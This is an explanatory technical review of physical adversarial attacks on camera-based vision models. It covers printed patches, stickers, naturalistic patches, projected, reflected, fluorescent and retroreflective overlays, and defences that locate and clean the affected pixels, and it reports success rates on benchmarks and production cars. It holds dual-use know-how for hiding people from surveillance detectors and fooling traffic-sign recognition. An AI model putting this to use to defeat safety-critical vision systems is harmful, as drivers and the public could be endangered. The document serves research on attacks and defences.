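# Physical adversarial patches, stickers and reflective overlays: finding them in camera images and cleaning the smallest necessary region

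## What is a physical adversarial patch, and what does cleaning one involve?

A physical adversarial patch is a printed pattern, sticker or patch of light that someone places in a scene so that a computer-vision model misreads the camera image. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a sticker that, when placed on a table beside a banana, made an image classifier label the photograph "toaster". Researchers have since made patches that hide people from detection software and others that make it report objects that are not there. Other researchers have built defences that find the patch in the image, replace its pixels and pass the repaired image to the model.

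A camera image is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. The victim model is the neural network that processes this grid and that the attacker wants to fool. It may be a classifier, which assigns one label and a probability to the whole image, or an object detector, which returns a list of objects. For each object, the detector gives a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a category such as "person", and a confidence score.

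A detector produces that list by narrowing down a much longer one. YOLOv2, the target in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), divides the image into cells 32 pixels wide and makes five predictions per cell, so an image of 416 by 416 pixels yields 845 candidate boxes. It then drops low-scoring candidates and merges overlapping ones. YOLOv2 does all this in one pass, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might hold an object and then classify each region. An attacker can fool a classifier by changing one answer, but hiding a person from a detector requires lowering the score of every candidate box that would have covered that person.

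### The patch as an equation

Brown and colleagues described the attack with an operator that scales and rotates a patch and writes it over part of an image. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, a paper on defence, give the resulting image in full. In slightly shortened notation it is

$$x_{adv} = M \odot A(P) + (1 - M) \odot x$$

Here $x$ is the image without the patch, $P$ is the pattern, and $A(P)$ is the pattern after the attacker has scaled, rotated and positioned it. The patch mask $M$ is 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The patch therefore replaces every pixel it covers and leaves the rest unchanged. In an image of 416 by 416 pixels, a square patch 60 pixels wide sets 3,600 of the 173,056 mask entries to 1, or about 2%.

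A printed patch blocks the camera's view of whatever is behind it, so nobody has to carry out this calculation. The equation is an idealisation because a real lens blurs the patch's border into its surroundings. It also does not fit projected light or a translucent film, which mix with the surface behind them.

Most earlier work on fooling image models studied faint noise spread over the whole picture. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, so $\|x_{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. The change can be invisible to a human, but the attacker usually needs access to the image data after the camera has recorded it. A patch attack needs no such access, and it can change the pixels the patch covers by any amount while leaving most of the image alone. The defender can therefore use the intact pixels, perhaps 98% of the image, as context for repairing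 the rest, which isn't possible when noise affects every pixel. But the defender doesn't know in advance which pixels are intact.

### What attackers want, and what the camera does to their patches

Brown and colleagues suggested that a small sticker can outweigh everything else in a photograph because of the classification task itself. A photograph may contain several items but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to pick out the most salient item, and a patch can be more salient than any real object. They expected that an object detector would report their toaster patch as a toaster and detect the other objects as usual.

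Researchers now call that outcome a creating attack: the detector reports an object that isn't there. *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patch on a billboard that surveillance software mistakes for a suspect vehicle. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical patch on a road that makes a self-driving car brake or swerve for a nonexistent vehicle, while a human onlooker cannot tell why. In a hiding attack, the detector misses an object that is present. Thys and colleagues did this with a piece of cardboard, about 40 cm square, held in front of a person's body. Some papers call creating attacks "appearing" or "false positive" attacks, and hiding attacks "false negative" attacks.

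The remaining goal is misclassification, where the detector finds an object, such as a stop sign, and draws the box correctly but assigns the wrong category. This is the only possible goal against a plain classifier. Misclassification can overlap with hiding. When Thys and colleagues tried to lower the score for "person", their patch tended to switch the person to another category, and in one case the patch looked like a teddy bear.

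The attacker's goal also affects what a repair has to achieve. After a creating attack, the repair has to remove a false box, and painting over the patch may well be enough. After a hiding attack, the detector has to detect the person again, which is possible only if enough of the person remains visible around the repaired region.

A pattern that works as a digital file may fail once it is printed on card and placed in front of a camera. Thys and colleagues list several things that can vary, including the lighting, the patch's rotation, its size relative to the person, the viewing angle, and camera noise and blur. Printers can also reproduce only some colours. An attacker who can't control these conditions needs a pattern that works on average across many of them, and Braunegg and colleagues note that patterns made without regard to such variation typically fail in the real world. However,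 robust patterns tend to be more conspicuous. Braunegg and colleagues left open whether this also makes them easier for software to find, but much of the work on defence depends on it doing so.

Patches are only one kind of physically realisable attack. *PBCAT* (2025) treats them as the simplest kind and also includes adversarial textures, which can cover an entire garment.

### Cleaning in four steps

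Some defences only raise an alarm and reject the image. That stops the attack but leaves the system without a usable picture while the patch is in view. Most defences that repair the image find the suspicious region, form a patch mask, replace the pixels under the mask, and then run the victim model again.

For example, a program by Jing and colleagues computes a heat map of how poorly each part of the image fits with the rest. It keeps the areas above a threshold and compares them with the outlines that a general-purpose segmentation network draws around everything in the picture. The outlined regions that overlap those areas enough become the mask. The program fills them with black and passes the image to the detector, which needs no modification.

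Writing $\hat M$ for the defender's estimate of the mask and $R$ for whatever procedure supplies the new pixels, the cleaned image is

$$\hat x = \hat M \odot R(x_{adv}) + (1 - \hat M) \odot x_{adv}$$

which has the same form as the patch equation and undoes it. If $\hat M$ equalled $M$ and $R$ recovered the hidden surface exactly, the result would be $x$. In practice the mask will be somewhat too small, so that live patch pixels survive, or too large, so that real content disappears. When there is no patch at all, which for most cameras is nearly always, the right mask is empty.

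Ma and colleagues changed the order of the steps because, they say, the usual order risks deleting regions that contain no patch. Their program first regenerates the whole image with a generative model, then finds where the new version differs most from the original and copies new pixels into those places only. If it wrongly marks a stretch of wall, it replaces it with a plausible piece of wall instead of blacking it out. They call this approach "regenerate and rectify", in contrast to the more common "detect and remove".

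### Minimal cleaning

How much of the image should the mask cover? One can put the aim as a constrained problem:

$$\min_{\hat M} \; |\hat M| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\hat x) = y$$

where $f$ is the victim model, $|\hat M|$ the number of pixels that the mask marks, and $y$ the correct output for the scene. In words, alter as few pixels as will make the model's output correct again. This is a device for arranging the methods and not a result from the literature, but it brings out some points that are easy to overlook. The smallest sufficient mask need not coincide with the patch, since spoiling part of the pattern may be enough to break its effect. Whether a given mask suffices depends on the filling $R$ as well as on the mask. And the problem may have no solution, if the patch covers so much of an object that no repair of the image brings it back.

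The defender cannot solve the problem directly, because the correct output $y$ is unknown. Covering a region and checking whether the detector's output changes is not enough to show that the region held a patch. For example, a reported car disappears from the output when the defender covers the patch that produced it in a creating attack, but also when the defender covers a real car.

The image above has $2^{173{,}056}$ possible masks. A defender who considers only square masks on a coarse grid can try them all, but still faces the harder problem of deciding which of the resulting outputs to believe.

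Each family of defences therefore replaces the unknown condition with something measurable: an odd texture statistic, the output of a network trained on known patches, a departure from what clean images look like, or agreement among the model's outputs under many different masks. These substitutes require different knowledge. Ma and colleagues assume that the defender has the clean images used to train the detector, whereas Jing and colleagues use neither training images nor examples of attacks. Researchers testing a defence can check its output afterwards against annotated images, which its users don't have.

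### Measuring success

The basic measure of position is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. If a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and a detector returns a box of the same size 25 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the error is 50 pixels, they share 10,000 out of 30,000, and the IoU is 0.33. A common rule, which the *INRIA Pedestrian Detector* software also follows, counts a box as correct when its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5, so the second box fails even though it covers half of the person.

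Average precision (AP) combines these verdicts over a whole test set. Suppose the photographs contain four people and the detector returns four boxes. We go through the boxes from most to least confident, updating precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of the four people found so far) after each one.

| Confidence | IoU with true box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
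|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each person found adds a strip 0.25 wide and as high as the precision at that point, so here AP = 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or about 0.69. AP@0.5 means AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Thys and colleagues took the true boxes from the detector's own output on the clean images rather than from human annotators, so their clean score is perfect by construction.

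The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attacker gets the intended result. Its value depends on which people are counted. If each of the four people wears a hiding patch and the detector finds only one of the three it found before, it now misses three of the four, an ASR of 75%. A study that counts only the people the detector found without the patches would report two in three, or 67%.

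Braunegg and colleagues count a creating attack as successful when the detector returns a box at the patch with confidence above 0.30 and an IoU of at least 0.10. They set the overlap threshold this low because patches often produce a cluster of small boxes. They discard boxes more than twice the size of the patch because these may belong to a real object, such as the bench the patch is sitting on.

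IoU also measures how well a defender's mask matches the true patch mask, and it can be averaged in two ways. Suppose a defence marks a patch of 10,000 pixels perfectly in one image and misses a patch of 100 pixels in another. Pooling all pixels gives an IoU of 0.99, while averaging the two images' scores gives 0.5. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports both.

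### The test sets

INRIA-Person is a collection of photographs of upright people that predates adversarial patches. According to *Pedestrian Detection*, by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, it has 614 training photographs showing 1,208 pedestrians and 288 test photographs showing 566, plus 1,218 training and 453 test photographs with nobody in them. The people are large (the median height is 279 pixels) and mostly unobstructed. This suits patch research, which needs a visible torso to put the patch on, and researchers normally paste the patches in digitally. However, scores on INRIA-Person are a poor guide to performance on distant or half-hidden pedestrians.

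APRICOT consists of 1,011 photographs of printed adversarial patches. Braunegg and colleagues designed 60 patches, a round and a square one for each combination of ten object categories and three detectors. All are meant for creating attacks, which make a detector report an object that isn't there. In the summer of 2019, twenty volunteers took three patches each to public places and photographed them with their phones, indoors and outdoors. Each photograph contains one patch, which generally fills about 2% of the picture. Annotators judged about 59% of the views to be angled and only 1.5% severely angled, and in about a quarter of the photographs the patch is not flat. Six patches (138 photographs) form the development set and the other 54 (873 photographs) form the test set.

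The APRICOT dataset originally supplied only a bounding box for each patch; *Segment and Complete* (2021) added masks that three annotators drew by hand. The ordinary objects in the scenes have no labels, so the dataset is much less useful for measuring how the repair affects the rest of the image than for testing whether a defence finds printed patches.

The largest of the three is the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE) benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, which tests 11 defences against 13 attack methods across 11 detectors. The attacks produced 94 patches, including naturalistic ones that look like ordinary pictures of things such as dogs. The researchers applied these to images from INRIA-Person and from COCO, a general collection of labelled everyday photographs. This produced 94,000 images of 416 by 416 pixels, 56,400 for training defences and 37,600 for testing them. The attacker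 has full knowledge of the detector but, in the basic tests, not of the defence. Three of the 13 attacks are versions of one method, T-SEA, according to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, so the attacks are a little less varied than 13 separate methods would be.

All 94,000 images are digital composites, so the patches lack the colour shifts caused by printing and the edge blur caused by a lens. Zheng and colleagues tested physical patches separately, on a far smaller set of 540 phone-camera frames. These covered 30 types of patch at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and at angles from −90° to 90°.

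## How well do printed patches and stickers work in front of a camera?

Early studies reported high success rates for printed patches, but mostly against models whose inner workings the researchers knew, and in pictures whose distance, angle and framing they chose. Success rates were much lower in later tests on unfamiliar models, at longer distances and in real cars, although a few attacks still worked every time.

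### The first printed patches

Brown and colleagues optimised a single pattern for its average effect over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, so that it would work in scenes the attacker had never seen. In the demonstration with the banana, VGG16, one of the five classifiers the patch was built to fool, went from 97% confidence in "banana" to 99% in "toaster". The larger test was digital. The researchers pasted patches at random positions into 400 images at each patch size, and the patches did far better than an ordinary picture of a toaster. The printed patch also had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. The researchers suspected that printing had weakened it, since they had not restricted the patch to colours a printer can reproduce.

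In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put the stickers on the target object itself. Black and white strips on a real stop sign made a classifier label it a 45 mph speed limit sign at all 15 combinations of distance and angle they tried, from 5 to 40 feet. When they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second set of stickers, which imitated graffiti lettering, worked from only 10 of the 15 positions. All five failures were at 5 or 10 feet, so the attack does not always work better at close range.

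The 100% figure came from pictures that the researchers cropped by hand so that the sign appeared as it had in the images used to design the stickers. With a partly random crop, the success rate against the same classifier averaged 70%. A car's software must find the sign on its own before it can classify it. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues soon showed that the stop-sign attack did not fool the best object detectors of the time, though Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to the YOLO detector.

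Thys and colleagues attacked a detector from the start, and chose to hide people because people vary in appearance far more than stop signs do. On INRIA-Person images with digitally pasted patches, their best pattern cut recall from 100% to 26.46%, while a random-noise patch of the same size cut it only to 87.14%. Covering part of the body therefore accounted for about 13 points of the drop, and the pattern itself for another 61. They published video footage of the printed board but no success rate. They wrote that the board seemed to work quite well if the person held it in the right position, and that their patches did not transfer well to the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN.

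Ma and colleagues later tested printed patches of this type, 12 inches (30 cm) square and attached to a person, in 600 video frames. Without a defence, the attack on YOLOv3 succeeded in 99% of indoor frames, 80% of frames in outdoor light and 100% of frames in outdoor shadow. On Faster R-CNN the rates were 42%, 43% and 36%. Both sets of rates overstate the attack's success, because the researchers counted a person as hidden unless the detector found them with a confidence above 0.9, whereas Thys and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.4. A person detected with a confidence of 0.85 would count as hidden in Ma's test, although most surveillance software would still raise the alarm.

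### Patches that look like ordinary pictures, and patterned clothes

The patches described so far are garish, and a guard who saw one might find it suspicious. To make a naturalistic patch, the attacker searches only among pictures an image generator can produce, such as dogs or flowers. This rules out most patterns that would disturb the detector, possibly including the most effective ones.

In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, patches designed to look natural were weaker attacks than patches that ignore appearance. Without a defence, average precision (AP, where lower means a stronger attack) was 33.89 under the patch of Thys and colleagues and 36.57 under the more recent T-SEA, neither of which tries to look natural. AP was 71.23 under DM-NAP, which uses a diffusion model, and 73.48 under GNAP, which uses an older type of generator.

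Ma and colleagues found a smaller but still large difference when they retrained three attacks for each of three detectors. Their scores for person detection on INRIA-Person, again without a defence, were as follows (AP@0.5, in per cent):

| Detector | No patch | Patch of Thys and colleagues | Naturalistic patch | Clothing texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.0 | 49.8 | 70.7 | 74.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 96.3 | 51.0 | 71.3 | 59.8 |
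| DETR | 94.5 | 65.6 | 87.7 | 87.1 |

The naturalistic patch is about half as effective as the conspicuous one against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and less than a quarter as effective against DETR, a transformer-based detector. An attacker may accept the weaker effect because people pay less attention to naturalistic patches and many defences miss them.

A board works only while it faces the camera, but a clothing texture repeats over a whole shirt or dress, so the camera sees some of the pattern from any side. Zheng and colleagues measured an AP of 44.41 under the texture attack TC-EGA, which falls between their results for the conspicuous and the naturalistic patches. However, both teams pasted a flat piece of the texture onto each person, and Ma and colleagues imitated clothing only by making the piece somewhat larger than the other patches. These scores give little idea of how well a worn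 garment would work, because a flat piece doesn't cover the person from every side as the design intends.

### From the printer to the camera

Attacks on traffic signs have also become less conspicuous. In December 2025 Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, described a patch shaped as a thin ring along the edge of a sign, which leaves the number or symbol in the middle untouched. On average it takes up less than 10% of the image. (Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Fluorescent Veil*, avoid visible stickers in another way, with fluorescent ink.)

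Ji and colleagues printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone in daylight, at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, from straight ahead and from 15° to either side. The attack succeeded 78.3% of the time against the classifier the patches were made for, and 43.3% to 51.7% of the time against three others. The best digital result against the first classifier was 84.09%, so printing seems to have weakened the attack only a little. But they chose to print the examples that had transferred best between models, and they cropped the photographs before classifying them. They also printed the whole sign, so they didn't test stickers on real metal road signs.

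Attack success fell with distance even within a metre and a half. Zheng and colleagues found the same over a longer range with patches against person detectors. AP rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to 9 metres, so the detector found most of the people the patch had hidden at close range.

Geometry explains much of this. In an image 416 pixels wide, taken by a camera with a 60° field of view, a board 40 cm wide spans about 48 pixels at 3 metres and 16 at 9 metres. Its area falls from about 2,300 pixels to 256. The person shrinks by the same factor, but a detector can recognise a person from a coarse outline, while the patch depends on finer detail that the camera no longer records.

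Turning the patch away from the camera also makes it look narrower. At 15° it loses only about 3% of its apparent width, which may be why Ji and colleagues saw little difference between their viewing angles. At 60° it loses half. Zheng and colleagues found that defended detectors scored 30–50% lower when the patch was within about 30° of facing the camera than at other angles.

Strong light also weakened the patches in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. Bright light might wash out the printed colours or show the person more clearly, and we can't tell from the tests which explanation is right. In the frames recorded by Ma and colleagues, the patch did worse in outdoor light than in shadow against YOLOv3, but slightly better against Faster R-CNN.

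Printing and photography change the colours. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a printer makes errors even with colours it can reproduce, and that a camera may fail to register a very faint pattern. The camera's software also adjusts the white balance, removes noise, sharpens edges and compresses the file, in ways that vary between cameras. Ji and colleagues used a single phone model, as did Zheng and colleagues, so their results don't show how much less effective an attack is when the victim has a different camera.

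For these reasons, *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) treats digital results as the worst case for the defender. This is sensible when the attacker knows the model, but it does not show how the same sticker will affect a different model.

### What counts as a success

With APRICOT's printed patches, the question of whether digital results carry over does not arise. Ma and colleagues ran the three detectors that these patches target on the test photographs, and kept the original success rule with its low thresholds for confidence and overlap. An untargeted attack may produce any label, while a targeted attack has to produce the label that the patch's designers chose. The success rates without a defence were:

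| Detector | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.171 | 0.589 |
| SSD | 0.017 | 0.315 |
| RetinaNet | 0.059 | 0.368 |
| Average | 0.082 | 0.424 |

In the same photographs, therefore, printed patches work two times in five by the untargeted measure and one time in twelve by the targeted one. Which figure matters depends on the harm. A car might brake for any false obstacle, but someone who wants surveillance software to report a particular kind of vehicle needs a targeted success. The untargeted rate may also overstate the effect of the adversarial pattern, since it would include cases where the detector mistakes a harmless printed square for a book or a kite, as it can.

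A defence can lower the targeted success rate on APRICOT by at most 8 percentage points on average, because the attack fails more than nine times in ten without one.

The choice of rule had a similar effect on the stop-sign results. When Eykholt and colleagues tested their second classifier with partly random crops, it reported the intended speed limit in 60% of cases but was wrong in every case. They counted a success only if the classifier had read a clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle, to avoid crediting the stickers with errors it would have made anyway, for example because the picture was blurred.

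### Stickers against commercial cars

All these rates count single pictures, but a driver depends on what the car displays after its camera has seen a sign many times. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested hiding attacks on four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They rebuilt three published attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues', and made versions of each with two publicly available detectors because they had no access to the cars' software. They tested these versions on the stop signs and 25 mph signs that each car could recognise, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version, and drove past the sign three times for each combination.

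In 28 of the 30 combinations, every attempt failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers against models unknown to the attacker. Poor reproduction probably does not explain the difference, because the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models used to make them. The other two combinations worked in all three runs. Both hid a stop sign from the same car model, and one used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred between research models only 18.9% of the time. Three runs are too few to give a reliable rate for any one combination, because an attack that works 30% of the time would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The 84 failures in 90 runs are much stronger evidence that these attacks do not work on cars in general.

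Wang and colleagues found that three of the four car models store a sign once they have detected it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove on. The car still treated the sign as present until it had passed the spot. Eykholt and colleagues had expected a vehicle to take a majority vote over several frames. Under that scheme, a sticker that works in 84.8% of frames would nearly always succeed. If the car stores signs, an attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to work only once.

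Suppose that a car has $n$ chances to detect a sign and that the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{create}} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If both attacks work in half of all frames ($p = 0.5$) and $n = 5$, the hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and the creating attack 96.9%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so outcomes in different frames are not independent and the real gap will usually be smaller. Still, when Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks to account for storage, some success rates fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even for attackers who knew the model.

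But storing signs can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the road. The one car model that did not store signs resisted all six attacks, and the only model the stickers fooled did store them. A simpler explanation is that stickers made for one model often don't work on another. The low test speed may also have helped the cars. The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, which gives a camera about 22 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres away. At 30 mph it would have less than 4 seconds, so a hiding attack would have to work for a much shorter time.

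## How do reflected, projected and fluorescent overlays differ from printed patches?

A printed patch hides the surface behind it, while a light overlay usually leaves some of that surface visible. The surface still affects the recorded pixels, so a defence can sometimes calculate what it looked like without the overlay instead of guessing. But an overlay often has a fainter border than a sticker, and it may be gone by the time anyone inspects the scene.

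### What one pixel records

In the patch equation every mask entry is 0 or 1, because the camera sees either the patch or the surface. A translucent film needs values in between. If $s$ is the surface's value, $c$ the film's colour and $\alpha$ its opacity, the camera records

$$v = (1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha\,c$$

Take one colour channel on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with $s = 120$, $c = 250$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. The recorded value is 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 250 = 172. An opaque sticker of the same colour would give 250 over any surface. Anyone who knows the film's colour and opacity can undo the mixture:

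$$s = \frac{v - \alpha c}{1-\alpha} = \frac{172 - 100}{0.6} = 120$$

The defender normally knows neither. If he guesses an opacity of 0.5, the same calculation gives 94. An untouched surface of 172 would also produce the same pixel. Dividing by $1-\alpha$ also magnifies camera noise, by a factor of 1.7 here and 10 at an opacity of 0.9.

The film's opacity and colour can be estimated by comparing pixels on either side of its border. Suppose the film lies across two colours of a sign, which have values of 120 and 40 just outside the film and 172 and 124 just inside it. The difference between the two colours shrinks from 80 to 48, or 0.6 times its original size, so the film's opacity is 0.4 and its colour value is 250. This method only works if the film is uniform.

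Projected light follows a different rule. It adds to the light already falling on the surface, and the surface reflects a share of the total. For a matt surface with reflectance $\rho$, existing light $E$, added light $L$ and an exposure factor $k$,

$$v = \min\big(255,\; k\rho\,(E + L)\big)$$

before the camera adjusts the tones. If the added light is half as strong as the existing light, surfaces of 120 and 40 become 180 and 60. Their ratio stays at 3 to 1, whereas the film reduced it to about 1.4 to 1. A shadow fits the same equation with a negative $L$.

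The 255 in the equation is the highest value the sensor can record. If the added light is 1.5 times as strong as the existing light, a surface with a pixel value of 120 should rise to 300 and one with a value of 200 should rise to 500. The camera records 255 for both, so no calculation on that frame can tell them apart.

Researchers often apply the film equation to light as well, though it is only an approximation there. In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated glowing fluorescent ink by blending coloured circles into the picture. Black circles had the lowest success rate of the 27 colours they tried, and they note that no real fluorescent material emits black. *VIPA* (2026), a paper on projector attacks, follows the physics more closely. It treats the image as the joint result of the projector, the scene and the camera's position, and compares it with the same scene under plain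 grey light.

### What changes for finding and cleaning

Many methods for finding printed patches look for abrupt borders or unusually busy texture, but a patch of light may have neither. The edge of an unfocused beam spreads over many pixels, and the lettering on a sign continues underneath it. The patch mask also has no obvious boundary. A high threshold leaves faint contamination outside the mask, while a low one causes the defence to replace nearly intact pixels.

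An overlay that comes and goes is harder to catch by inspection, but the defender can compare frames with and without it, which a sticker doesn't usually allow. In the example above, dividing the lit frame by the unlit one gives 180/120 = 1.5 on the lighter surface and 60/40 = 1.5 on the darker one, so the lettering cancels out and the shape of the light remains. The calculation needs an unlit frame, accurate alignment between the two frames and no clipped pixels, and these conditions are hard to meet from a moving car.

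If the surface is still visible through the overlay, cleaning can aim to recover it. On a speed limit sign, this is safer than filling the region with plausible content, because a plausible digit may be the wrong one. Pixel count is then a poor measure of minimal cleaning, because subtracting a faint tint may alter every pixel of the sign while removing less information than blacking out a small square.

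The tests on APRICOT, INRIA-Person and APDE use only printed or pasted patterns, so they give no evidence on any of this.

### Reflected sunlight, projectors and lens films

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied reflected sunlight in *RFLA*. The camera records a single flat-coloured shape, from a triangle to a hexagon, across the object. Their program searches for the position, size, colour and opacity that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the correct label. They capped the opacity at 0.7 to avoid hiding the object, so every pixel keeps at least 30% of the surface's value.

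On 1,000 digital photographs and six classifiers, the average success rate rose from 98.0% with triangles to 99.5% with hexagons. Two methods that paste opaque patches succeeded between 23% and 79% of the time, depending on the classifier. This doesn't show that light is more effective than print, because the shapes could be nearly as wide as the picture and the program optimised their position, which one of the patch methods does not do. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other patch method needs two or more patches to work well.

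The physical test was much smaller. The researchers printed six of the photographs, cast light on them in eight colours and took pictures from 2 metres away, which gave 48 pictures for each light source. The attack succeeded in 39 of them (81.25%) with sunlight and 42 (87.5%) with a flashlight. The rates were identical for three classifiers, although the researchers had designed the shapes for only one of them. This suggests the attack may work on classifiers it wasn't designed for, but six flat prints are weak evidence. The researchers also showed examples on a stop sign, without a success rate, and expect the attack to work less well in fog and rain.

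Reflected sunlight has an advantage over a projector or laser because it gets stronger as the day gets brighter ($L$ rises with $E$ in the equation above). The light from a projector or laser stays the same, so its share of the total falls as the surroundings brighten.

A projector can cast a detailed pattern instead of a single shape. *CAPAA* (2025) reports that patterns optimised for one classifier often fail on others, so its method optimises against several at once. It also aims to withstand changes in the camera's position. Projecting onto faces is also difficult because skin reflects light unevenly. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes a system that models the projected light, the skin's reflectance and the room light together. Another system in the survey shines an infrared laser directly into the camera's sensor, so the pattern never falls on the face.

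Yuan and colleagues cite three attacks that put a sticker or translucent coloured film on or in front of the camera lens, and call the approach unrealistic because the attacker needs access to the camera. Such a film is too close to the camera to be in focus, so it appears as a soft tint, and it stays at the same pixels while the scene moves. A defender could therefore look for it by averaging many frames from a moving car, which would blur the scene but leave the tint. Averaging would not reveal a patch of light on a sign, because the patch moves with the sign and would vanish.

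### Patches that appear only under certain light

Fluorescent ink is nearly transparent until ultraviolet light makes it glow. Yuan and colleagues put it on traffic signs and filmed them with the front cameras of a Tesla Model Y. They ran research models on the video, so the results don't show how Tesla's own software would respond. The ranges below are success rates in per cent across two detectors for the creating and hiding attacks and four classifiers for misclassification.

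| Ambient light (lux) | Creating | Hiding | Misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98.3–98.7 | 87.8–91.6 | 98.9–100 |
| 500 | 93.4–98.7 | 80.1–83.6 | 95.4–99.4 |
| 1,000 | 88.3–95.2 | 64.9–69.2 | 92.2–94.3 |
| 2,000 | 86.1–94.1 | 48.4–53.8 | 84.0–90.6 |
| 3,000 | 83.4–89.6 | 25.9–31.5 | 74.6–84.1 |

The abstract's figure of 98.31% "in low-light conditions" is the lowest rate in the first row, excluding the hiding attack. *The Fluorescent Veil*, the 2025 conference version by Yuan and colleagues, keeps that figure. The hiding attack also weakens fastest as ambient light increases. Ambient light becomes 15 times as strong between 200 and 3,000 lux, but the glow does not increase in proportion. The researchers also suggest that detectors tolerate marks on a real sign better than marks on a blank one. They write that creating attacks work even in clear daylight, but their brightest test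 was at 3,000 lux, and direct sun can exceed 100,000 lux.

In simulation, the team set the ink's opacity between 0.7 and 0.9. The surface then contributes only 10% to 30% of each pixel, and the correction multiplies camera noise by 3 to 10. If real ink glows this strongly, cleaning the sign in a single lit frame would be almost as hard as removing a sticker from the image.

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so at night a car's headlights make it appear bright to that car's camera but much dimmer from elsewhere. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) tested retroreflective patches that match the sign's colour by day. Unlike the other overlays, these patches completely hide the surface underneath, and only their own brightness and tint change with the light.

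The time of day when the attack works depends on the sign. Against stop signs, the success rate was 41.5% at 1,170 lux, 85.9% at 900 lux and 100% at 530 lux, about ten minutes before sunset. Against 65 mph signs, it stayed above 90% at up to 4,000 lux. The patch's size and position also matter. In simulations, patches of random size and position fooled the models in at most 24% of cases, while optimised ones often reached 100%. But some models resisted even the optimised patches, including one version of Faster R-CNN that missed the stop sign in at most 5% of cases.

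The team then drove towards the signs at 5, 15 and 25 km/h and counted the frames in which the model missed or misread them. The abstract gives a success rate of at least 93.4% at 35 metres. This holds at 5 km/h, but at 25 km/h the attack fooled one classifier in only 87.2% of frames between 40 and 45 metres. Between 15 and 20 metres, the success rate against stop signs ranged from 28% to 78%.

Tsuruoka and colleagues consider the weaker results at close range unimportant, because by then the car should already have decided whether to stop. That may be true at normal road speeds, but at 25 km/h a car braking firmly needs only about 5 metres to stop, so it could still stop in time if the camera first recognised the sign at 20 metres.

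Their results on production cars are more worrying. A 2024 Toyota Yaris recognised a Japanese 30 km/h sign in 95% of 20 runs without the patch and 40% with it. For a 2024 Nissan e-Note, the figures were 90% and 25%. The printed stickers in the earlier four-car test never worked on a speed limit sign. Tsuruoka and colleagues attribute the difference to the steady reflection, which lasts as long as the headlights reach the patch and so can outlast a car's memory for signs. But the two studies used different cars and signs, and the runs with the new patch were at 5 km/h.

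The patches made the signs look only slightly more unnatural to people. Fifty participants rated how unnatural the signs looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.04 with the patch and 1.81 without. Earlier sticker attacks scored 3.69 or more.

### Five defences that don't look for a patch

Yuan and colleagues report that fluorescent patches succeeded at least 96.72% of the time against five common defences. They tested image smoothing, feature compression, random changes to the input, adversarial training (training on attacked images) and defensive dropout (switching off parts of the network at random). These defences lowered the success rate by at most 2.44 percentage points for any model.

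All five defences try to make the classifier less sensitive to disturbances in general. None of them locates the glowing region, masks it or restores the sign, so the result doesn't show how well a detect-and-clean defence would work. The tests covered only misclassification. Two of the defences also reduced accuracy on normal signs so much that a car maker would reject them even if they stopped the attack. With dropout, every model classified fewer than 60% of normal signs correctly, and with adversarial training, all but one model scored below 40%.

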